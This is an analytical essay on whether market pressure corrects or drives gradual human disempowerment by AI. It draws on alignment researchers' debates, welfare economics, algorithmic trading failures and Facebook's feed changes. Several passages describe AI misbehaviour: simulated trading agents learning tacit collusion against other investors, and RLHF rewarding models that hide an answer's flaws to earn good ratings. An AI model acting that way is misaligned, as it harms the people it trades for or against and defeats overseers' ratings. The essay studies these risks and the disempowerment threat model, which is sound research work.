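# Do markets correct or drive gradual human disempowerment by AI?

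## The claim that markets will fix slow-arriving AI risks, and the reply

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, with no sudden seizure of power. Firms, governments and households hand over work and decisions a little at a time because each step saves them money or effort, and eventually people have little say left. Most work on catastrophic risk from AI concerns other dangers, such as deliberate misuse or an abrupt attack by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developer, owner or user wants.

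People who worry about AI disagree about how commercial pressure affects gradual disempowerment. Some expect companies to fix faults in their AI products as they appear, because faulty products lose customers. They conclude that outside safety work will matter less than it would if powerful AI arrived all at once. Others reply that the same pressure encourages delegation, which means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person used to perform or make. The two claims are partly compatible, because fixing a product's faults can also make it a better replacement for staff.

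### Shlegeris's argument from slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years before it far exceeds human ability, while a fast takeoff leaves little time between the two. Even in a slow takeoff, those years are a short time for a legislature or a school system. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, explains how takeoff speed changes the work of reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

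Shlegeris argues that under a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it would do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Under a slow takeoff, AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. By then, many alignment problems will have appeared in weaker systems that pose no threat to humanity, and industry will be doing a lot of work on them. Shlegeris concludes that safety researchers should predict which parts of the problem industry will leave undone and work on those.

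Shlegeris gives the example of techniques that safety researchers had proposed: adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail), debate (having AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge better) and amplification schemes (using existing AI systems to help train and evaluate the next ones). Shlegeris had come to think that developers would adopt simple versions of all of these by default. A company with a system that answers questions will obviously use it to help check its successor's answers. Shlegeris was still unsure whether companies would push the techniques to their limits.

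This argument is about which problems are neglected, meaning that they receive little money and effort for their importance, so one more contribution counts for more. Suppose two problems are equally dangerous and ten people work on each. If customer complaints will put a thousand engineers on the first problem within five years, an eleventh researcher mostly gets an early start on something others would have solved anyway. If nobody else will ever join the second problem, the same researcher adds a tenth to all the effort it will ever receive. Takeoff speed can therefore change which problems are worth working on without changing how dangerous they are. It also makes the choice of research depend on what Shlegeris calls "sociological predictions about what things will be obvious to whom when".

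In the post, Shlegeris expects the larger, later group of industry researchers to be careless in some ways and short-sighted in others, and does not claim that lost sales will make companies fix every fault. The stronger claim that markets will fix AI also requires that someone notice the problem in a product, that the problem cost the seller money, and that the repair carry over to more capable systems. The repair may not carry over. Engineers could keep a self-driving car on the road with a thousand small patches and learn almost nothing that applies to a system that runs a company. People may also fail to notice the problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Shlegeris that firms work on a problem until customers stop seeing it, which does not necessarily mean that it is gone.

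### What industry has a reason to fund

Shlegeris left open which parts industry would neglect. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had already tried to name them. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas out of ten for how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were in 2020 and how neglected they would be by 2030. A separate score covered how much each area helps to prevent human extinction. The numbers are, by Critch's own description, entirely subjective. Seven of the ten areas give the picture:

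| Research area | What it is for | Helps prevent extinction | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Keeping a system working when its surroundings change | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form a machine can act on | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
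| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning readable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping a system from doing damage on the way to its goal | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Making AI systems and their developers answer for what they do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch attributes the low forecasts to commercial incentives. Technology companies cannot roll out products that break when conditions change, so they pay for robustness. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, so they pay for preference learning. Interpretability was neglected in 2020, but Critch expected companies to find that they could not develop products quickly without understanding their own systems.

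The differences in the table seem to depend on whether anybody can sell the result, rather than on whether a problem is simple or social. Training groups of machines to interact is about as multi-sided as AI research gets, yet Critch forecast that it would not be neglected at all by 2030, partly because companies will want fleets of machines that deal with one another. Agent foundations has no customers, and its forecast neglect stays near the top of the scale. Critch made the same point in conversation two months before the post, in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), saying that the work that stays neglected will be "both hard and not profitable". Critch expected present incentives to solve much of what people call alignment, at least for one AI system serving one person or institution, and hoped that a second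 wave of incentives would pay for transparency, fairness and accountability. Critch thought the danger of extinction came mostly from the problems that would remain.

That remainder consists largely of externalities, which are costs or benefits of a choice that fall on people other than the one who chooses. Critch's everyday example is driving. Alice gets to work on time but pollutes the air, and although the damage outweighs her gain, it is spread over so many people that she bears almost none of it. The same thing happens when two parties make a deal. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the standard economic account, in which parties who look after their own welfare ignore costs to others and so produce too much of whatever does the harm.

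Externalities are harder to deal with when many parties cause them together. Critch argues in the post that a harm is easier to define and punish legally when one party is responsible. Companies will therefore limit the side effects of their own products enough to sell them legally, while harms that arise between several companies' products continue. The interview gives the example of a patient who goes to a specialist appointment that nobody has cleared with the insurer and leaves with a large bill. The insurer, the call centre, the administrator and the doctor could each have prevented this, but none of them wanted it and no one in particular is at fault. Critch expects the worst AI failures to happen in this way, even as a great deal of serious safety work goes into faults for which the public does hold companies responsible.

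Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the post. He suggested that developers release a system when its qualities taken together are good enough, so research that makes reliability easier to achieve would lead to more reliable products. Critch replied that reliability dominates the decision, so progress on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano also thought that aligned systems could represent individual people's interests within markets and democracies, which would help existing institutions considerably. Critch answered that strengthening everyone's individual powers does not automatically make society healthier and could hasten a destructive outcome. Both argued from judgement rather than data. The disagreement about release dates matters for the hopeful argument because, if Critch is even partly right, each fault that companies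 repair also brings the next round of delegation closer.

### The reply: six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the slow path and argue that it is dangerous in its own right, even if AI abilities never jump and no AI system ever plots against anyone. Their case has six steps:

1. People live among large systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, which broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
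2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. One is explicit influence, deliberate steering such as voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit influence, which people have because firms, states and cultures cannot run without their work and cooperation.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
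4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. A company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying for rules that favour more of it.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

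Implicit influence is less familiar but more important to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interests, get it to a customer who has money to pay, and who has that money mainly because they can do useful work for somebody else. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If human work were no longer needed, money would stop flowing to the people whose wants the economy now serves, unless governments or owners redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

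Firms would make this change for ordinary reasons. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions about investments and suppliers. Training an employee takes years, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people and face few equivalent costs for machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that if firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it before AI is good enough, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

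None of this requires a defective product, which is where the reply differs from the hopeful argument. Kulveit and colleagues state that the drift can occur while every individual AI system follows its instructions. A buyer of such a system has nothing to complain about. Competition would lead the maker to improve it further, and each improvement removes a reason for keeping people involved.

How people would experience disempowerment depends on how far it goes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They might live on dividends or a universal basic income in an economy booming by the usual measures, while AI systems increasingly decide what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or protections. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI-run businesses outbidding people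 for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable while entertainment and other products of cheap computation are plentiful.

Relative disempowerment is a harder case for those who rely on market correction, because incomes rise and few customers are dissatisfied. It also differs from power concentration, in which influence passes to a small group of people rather than being lost by everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power, but they are concerned that AI systems could end up with much of it. Critics object that owners would keep control of the companies that use AI, and that society could respond once the harm was plain.

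The paper argues from incentives and offers no measurement showing that the process is under way. A version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 is labelled a position paper in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues are asking others to develop some of the indicators they want, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The labour share also stayed steady through a century of new machinery, which counts against a simple reading of their case. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work, including the complex tasks. But if people keep finding work that AI cannot do more cheaply, steps three to six lose most of their force.

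### Why a shrinking share need not count as a market failure

Even if the difference is real and people's share of income does fall, economists would not necessarily call this a market failure. They use the term for an outcome in which some people could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. Basic research is a familiar example. Competition pushes the price of information towards zero, so whoever pays for a discovery has trouble earning the money back, and private firms do less research than would benefit everybody. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recounts how governments have filled the gap with very large public spending.

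The standard of comparison is Pareto efficiency, under which an outcome is efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. By the first welfare theorem, any outcome a competitive market settles on is efficient if everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller is large enough to set prices, and people would always like a little more of something. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) explains the theorem at length.

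The proof is short. Imagine another arrangement that makes one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the person who gains must be getting something unaffordable, or that person would have bought it already. Everyone else must be getting goods worth at least as much as what they have now, since otherwise they could have bought those goods and had change left over for something they wanted more. Write $p$ for the prices, $x_i$ for what person $i$ has in the market outcome and $y_i$ for what the same person has in the imagined one. Adding up over everybody gives

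$$\sum_i p \cdot y_i > \sum_i p \cdot x_i$$

So the imagined arrangement is worth more in total than the actual one. But profit-seeking firms are already making the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the imagined arrangement is impossible.

The theorem holds no matter who owned what at the start, whether people were equals or one person owned nearly everything. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. This outcome is efficient if no slave can gain without a loss to someone else. Hammond notes that markets cannot by themselves undo injustice in the initial distribution of resources, skills and property.

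A model unrelated to AI comes close to the case of people whose work has lost its value. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop the usual textbook assumption that everyone could survive without trading. Their economy consists of farmers who need both land and labour to grow a crop. There is enough of each to feed everyone, but some farmers own no land, and there is more labour than the land can employ. In their first case, the wage falls until a full day's work buys exactly enough food to live on. Even then, some landless farmers may find no work, and they starve. The outcome is still efficient, because saving them would mean taking something from landowners. Coles and Hammond conclude that deaths of this kind "cannot possibly be market failures in any normal sense".

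In the model, redistributing land prevents the deaths whenever there is physically enough food, and so does an equal payment to everyone funded by income tax. Food subsidies do not save anyone. The situation is fairly close to absolute disempowerment, where people who own little except their ability to work would be in the landless farmers' position. The model also suggests that making AI's products cheaper might not help people who have no income, whereas giving them a share of the assets or the proceeds would. This extrapolates from a stylised farm economy, though, so it is limited evidence about AI.

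Economists can raise a different objection, that AI may break the theorem's assumptions. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem assumes that the one who chooses is also the one whose welfare is at stake, and that people's preferences exist before the market influences them. An AI system that buys or negotiates for somebody separates the chooser from the beneficiary. Perrier writes the gap as $D = U_d - W$, where $U_d$ is the AI delegate's objective and $W$ is the welfare of the person it acts for. An AI system that shapes what people want undermines the second assumption, because satisfying a desire the seller created is not the same as satisfying one's own.

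Perrier proves a repaired version of the theorem, under which the market outcome is efficient once such matters have a price or rules hold them fixed. This version still compares outcomes only within a given set of institutions and protected rights. An outcome could therefore count as efficient under institutions that give people very little say, and still be worse for them than an outcome that other institutions would allow.

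People can lose out in two ways. If AI creates externalities, or delegates that don't faithfully serve the people they act for, the loss can be a true market failure. The textbook remedy then comes from outside the market, such as a charge equal to the harm done to others. If everything is priced and people just have less to sell, economists may find no market failure. Neither situation gives a company a reason to act on its own.

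### Five questions for every case

A market corrects a harm when somebody who can stop it also gains by stopping it. The following questions split that condition into parts to check in each case. They draw on the arguments above, but the set is this reference's own.

1. Does anyone notice the harm? Shlegeris's argument begins with problems that show up in ordinary products. Relative disempowerment might show up only as a slowly falling share of influence during years of rising income.
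2. Can anyone trace it to its cause? A crash usually has a culprit. The unexpected medical bill had at least four candidates, and a change in what a whole society believes or can do may have thousands.
3. Does it cost whoever could stop it? A company pays for faults that drive its own customers away. It does not pay for the ones that land on strangers, unless a court or a tax makes it pay.
4. Does stopping it pay when rivals do not stop? A firm may see the harm clearly, regret it, and still lose business by keeping people in charge while its competitors hand over to AI. This separates harms that one careful company can fix from those that need an agreement or a law.
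5. Do those harmed still have money to spend? Boycotts and changes of supplier work through purchases. The landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model wanted food as much as anyone did, but they had no wages and no land to rent out, so their hunger did not count as demand.

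## Automated trading: crashes were fixed, the speed race was not

Stock trading is a useful first case because people have delegated almost all of it to programs. In the 1990s, people still handled most transactions in financial markets. Programs now handle nearly all of them. Some have malfunctioned and moved prices violently within minutes. Trading firms have also spent heavily to trade a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals. Firms and regulators have since contained the crashes fairly well, but the spending on speed continues.

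### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, spent months reconstructing the best-known crash. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the company apparently wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

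According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken five hours. This time, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The E-mini fell 3% in four minutes.

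At 2:45:28 the E-mini price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, and trading stopped for five seconds to let buyers return. The E-mini then steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares still traded at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels, in trades that the exchanges later cancelled, according to the SEC. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

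CME Group (2010) disputed the official emphasis on one seller. The sale made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of trading while it was under way. CME had a reputation to protect, but the figures suggest that the seller's program could hardly have caused such a fall without many others reacting.

CME could stop the E-mini by itself because the contract traded only there. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that all trade the same US shares. If one exchange halts a share alone, most of the orders go elsewhere, so share trading needed common rules. Within weeks, and with SEC approval, the exchanges adopted a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. From 2013 they replaced the pause with price bands. Exchanges now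 refuse trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pause trading if the price stays stuck at the edge of the band.

These rules limit the damage from a runaway program but don't improve the program itself, and they protect only the markets that have them. US Treasury bonds also had a sudden swing on 15 October 2014, which *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) mentions alongside the 2010 crash.

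### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure, two years after the flash crash, is a better test of the claim that companies fix whatever costs them money. Knight bore most of the cost itself, while the flash crash hurt many people who had nothing to do with the original sale. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

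Knight stopped using order-handling code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

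On 1 August the day went as follows:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** Trading opened. The eighth server received customers' orders and, with no working counter, went on sending new ones into the market after it had filled them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.
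- **Over the next 45 minutes** staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on the trades, nearly forty times the $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) later announced. Within a year Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

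Knight had a very strong financial incentive to avoid such errors, and it had already received a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks sent out prices based on test data. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly", with changes meant to stop the same problem from recurring. Companies may well fix each fault that costs them money and still be unprepared for the next one, so small failures may not teach industry how to prevent large ones.

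Regulation had not prevented the loss either. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that look erroneous or exceed preset financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

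Firms installed some safeguards for their own benefit. CME had a five-second stop before the crash, and Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when losses passed a limit. The market access rule requires more because a broker's mistakes also cost other people money. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders paid too much and others received too little. Knight had reason to guard against its own $460 million loss, but much less reason to spend money protecting other traders.

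### The race for speed

Crashes are easy to notice, and the firms involved usually lose money. Latency arbitrage means using a speed advantage to trade at a price that has just gone out of date. It makes money for the firms that do it and costs each investor very little.

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 is worth $100.00 a share. A market maker, a firm that makes money by always offering to buy and sell, bids $99.99 and asks $100.01. Then the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago jumps, and everyone can see that the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its old offer, and nine equally fast rivals send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the cancellation comes first only one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival with the same information buys at $100.01, and the market maker loses four cents a share.

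Budish, Cramton and Shim published the standard account of this in 2015 as *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. In their model, market makers recover the loss from ordinary investors through the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price. Write $s$ for the spread, $\lambda_{\text{invest}}$ for how often investors trade, $\lambda_{\text{jump}}$ for how often the value jumps and $J$ for the size of the jump. The spread settles where

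$$\lambda_{\text{invest}} \cdot \frac{s}{2} = \lambda_{\text{jump}} \cdot \Pr\left(J > \frac{s}{2}\right) \cdot E\left(J - \frac{s}{2} \,\Big|\, J > \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the prize for racing. If four investors trade for every five-cent jump, the two sides are equal at a two-cent spread. Each investor pays half the spread, or one cent, for a total of four cents, and the prize is also four cents. On average, the market maker loses 3.6 cents of what investors pay and keeps 0.4, which is what it would expect to earn by racing instead.

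Speed does not appear in the equation, so the prize and the spread would stay the same if every firm became twice as fast. In the model, firms keep entering the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize, so investors pay for all of that spending. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable from New York to Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete.

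Budish, Cramton and Shim checked the model against data from 2005 to 2011 on the S&P 500 future and the largest fund that tracks the index. The two prices move together over an hour or a minute, but over a few milliseconds they stop moving together, and each gap is a chance to trade. Firms became much faster over those years, but they did not compete the profits away. Trading on the gaps in this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

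Losses across the whole market were harder to measure. Ordinary exchange data record trades and standing offers but not failed attempts, so researchers could see who won a race but not that anyone had lost. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked at the UK's financial regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for its 350 largest companies. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. A race appears in the data as a successful order followed by others that arrived too late.

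Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races per day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares, accounting for 22% of trading volume. The winner usually beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, and together the races were worth roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. If share markets worldwide resembled London's in 2015, the total would be about $5 billion a year. That is a rough estimate, but the London measurement is unusually direct.

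### Why competing exchanges kept the race going

Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. Being a thousandth of a second faster would then matter only for news that arrives in the last hundredth of the interval. Even then, the nine rivals who want the fund at $100.01 would bid against one another, pushing the price towards $100.05. Most of the gain would go to the market maker who posted the offer, so it could afford a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues wrote that markets would probably also be less prone to small flash crashes.

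Budish describes a later model, built with Robin Lee and John Shim to answer the question "will the market fix the market?" US exchanges compete so hard for orders that they charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share. They earn over $1 billion a year from selling speed, such as faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions, which make trading cheaper for investors, wins customers and makes a profit. But once its rivals copy it, trading fees stay near zero and no exchange can sell speed any more. Exchanges that foresee this loss of revenue may all keep the existing design.

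A regulator could require batch auctions, but Budish thinks a smaller intervention that makes it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt them first might also work. A trading firm does not benefit from giving up its fast connections alone either, because it then loses more races.

### The gains to ordinary investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes buying and selling easier (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). They are right about automation as a whole. Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing people with programs measurably lowered the cost of trading, so investors have little reason to want human dealers back.

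Most of those falls seem to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second, so the gains from automation do little to justify the later speed race. Batch auctions would also keep the trading programs and remove only the reward for being slightly faster. The market passed most of the benefits of delegation on to customers but left in place a cost that few of them would notice.

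### Trading programs that learn

Older trading programs carried out people's decisions, but newer ones increasingly make the decisions themselves. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this shift, which began with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and now includes agents built on large language models (LLMs). The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

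Such programs might learn to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few well-informed traders repeatedly buy and sell. Each can profit by trading aggressively on its information, but that moves the price and leaves less profit for the others. If they all hold back, they earn more in total, at the expense of other investors. The programs learned to hold back in two ways, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

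When prices clearly reflected how aggressively everyone was trading, the programs traded cautiously until they saw a large price move, then all traded aggressively for a while. This works as a punishment for any program that abandons the cautious trading. In noisier markets, the programs learned badly. When an aggressive trade lost money by chance, a program would drop it and seldom try it again, so it never found out that the trade was usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". They warn that competition law may not cover either behavior, since it depends on evidence of communication or shared intent.

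Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the programs made none. This seems fair as a point about the word. Other investors lose money either way, but the possible remedies depend on whether the programs punish one another.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether trading programs punish a rival that stops colluding. They copied a running simulated market, forced one program in the copy to stop colluding for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. The programs had gone 86% of the way from competitive behaviour to a full cartel, yet the rival did not respond, and the program that stopped colluding profited. A competitor more willing to experiment could therefore take that profit, and ordinary competition might correct the problem. In a separate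 pricing game, programs of the same type answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money, so competition offers no such correction there. Language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train rarely punished a rival, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one.

Other simulations give mixed results. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) finds that some standard learning methods reach competitive prices where the method Dou and colleagues used does not. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a learning market maker took business from its rival by narrowing spreads. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that prices stayed closer to fair value as LLM traders replaced traders who acted at random, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds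 that markets of LLM traders settle on competitive prices less reliably than markets of people. Crashes also remain a concern, because agents with similar training may all trade the same way at once (*Agentic Trading*, 2026).

Hardly any of this evidence comes from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have examined such agents trading together live, and that no single firm's records could reveal collusion. Reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to detect it either. To find out whether learning programs are already holding back from competing in real markets, someone would probably have to collect data from many firms, as the UK regulator did for the speed race.

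### What people kept

People no longer did the trading, but they kept what would matter most in a case of gradual disempowerment. They owned the firms, took the profits and bore Knight's losses. The investors who paid for the speed race still had money and could still complain. People still wrote the rules, and they could demand an exchange's records, cancel trades and order Knight to hire an outside consultant. We can therefore learn little from trading about companies whose owners may be unable to control them, or about an economy in which most people cannot sell their labor. Trading is more like the competition among AI developers, where a company that slows down alone may also fall behind.

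Even so, keeping the power to change a rule did not mean that anyone used it. Budish points out that the cost of the speed race is too small for ordinary investors to worry about, while the few firms that profit from it have billions of dollars a year to defend. By the time of Budish's 2023 talk, eight years after the proposal for batch auctions was published, private exchanges had still not solved the problem.

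## News feeds and chat assistants: harms that users do not see or that they like

The speed race in trading continued partly because each investor lost too little to notice. John Wentworth made a similar point about AI products in general when he replied to Buck Shlegeris that firms stop working on a fault once customers stop seeing it. If Wentworth is right, most of the faults left in a mature product will be ones that customers do not see or do not blame on the product.

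Wentworth thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback would make this worse. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can earn the same good rating by giving a good answer or by hiding what is wrong with a bad one.

Shlegeris replied that wide use makes faults obvious. Shlegeris thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way people disliked, and that they knew this largely from using it. The public would learn the faults of chat assistants in the same way. Shlegeris also expected small AI accidents to persuade people whom arguments had failed to persuade.

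Wentworth thought the feed supported the opposite conclusion. Users disliked the feed when Facebook optimized it for clicks, so the company switched to another measure of success. Echo chambers, in which people see only opinions they share, are harder to spot because each person's own feed looks fine. But people can see what echo chambers do to others, and Facebook came under pressure over those too. Wentworth worried instead about effects that nobody notices or that nobody traces to the feed.

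Wentworth admitted that there was no widely recognised example. This is expected if such effects are hidden, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because any harm that researchers can document is at least partly visible. Researchers can still test a weaker claim, that companies fix what annoys users and leave harms that users overlook, tolerate or enjoy.

### What Facebook changed in 2018

Wentworth described the Facebook episode from memory, and the actual events were less clear-cut. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and show less non-advertising content from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, described the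 aim as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that changes to the feed cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 5%. Facebook accepted this drop, and Zuckerberg argued that the changes would make the company stronger in the long run.

The new ranking rewarded "meaningful social interactions", and posts that start arguments get many interactions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed internal Facebook documents that quoted a complaint from Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, that a piece that had readers arguing about race did well while articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (Political Wire, 2021), which quotes the Journal, reports that Facebook's own researchers found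 publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reactions. Staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier.

Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and blamed partisan divisions that predated it. Peretti was not neutral either, since BuzzFeed relied on Facebook to spread its articles. The staff warnings are harder to dismiss, but the public learned of them only when the documents leaked three years later.

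Facebook accepted that users would spend less time on it in order to deal with a fault it had acknowledged, which supports the hopeful argument. It is less clear that user complaints forced the change, and the change seems to have created a new fault, as Wentworth would expect. Advertisers, not users, also pay for the feed, and an angry user who stays for an hour sees about as many advertisements as a contented one.

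### An app that its users would pay to switch off

People may stay on a platform that they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked students how much money they would need to switch off their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks, first alone and then with others. The answers mattered because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to students whose answers implied that they would accept it.

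| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if other participants were asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for all participants at their university to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users' answers included | $43 | $9 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on keeping their account if everyone else kept theirs. When asked about everyone quitting together, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app.

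Both answers make sense if the app makes life worse for people who are not on it. Write $u$ for a student's well-being on TikTok, $v$ for the same student's well-being off it while everyone else stays on, and $w$ for well-being if nobody has it. The student will use the app as long as $u$ is greater than $v$, but benefits from its existence only if $u$ is greater than $w$. On average,

$$u - v = \$55, \qquad u - w = -\$24, \qquad \text{so} \quad w - v = \$79$$

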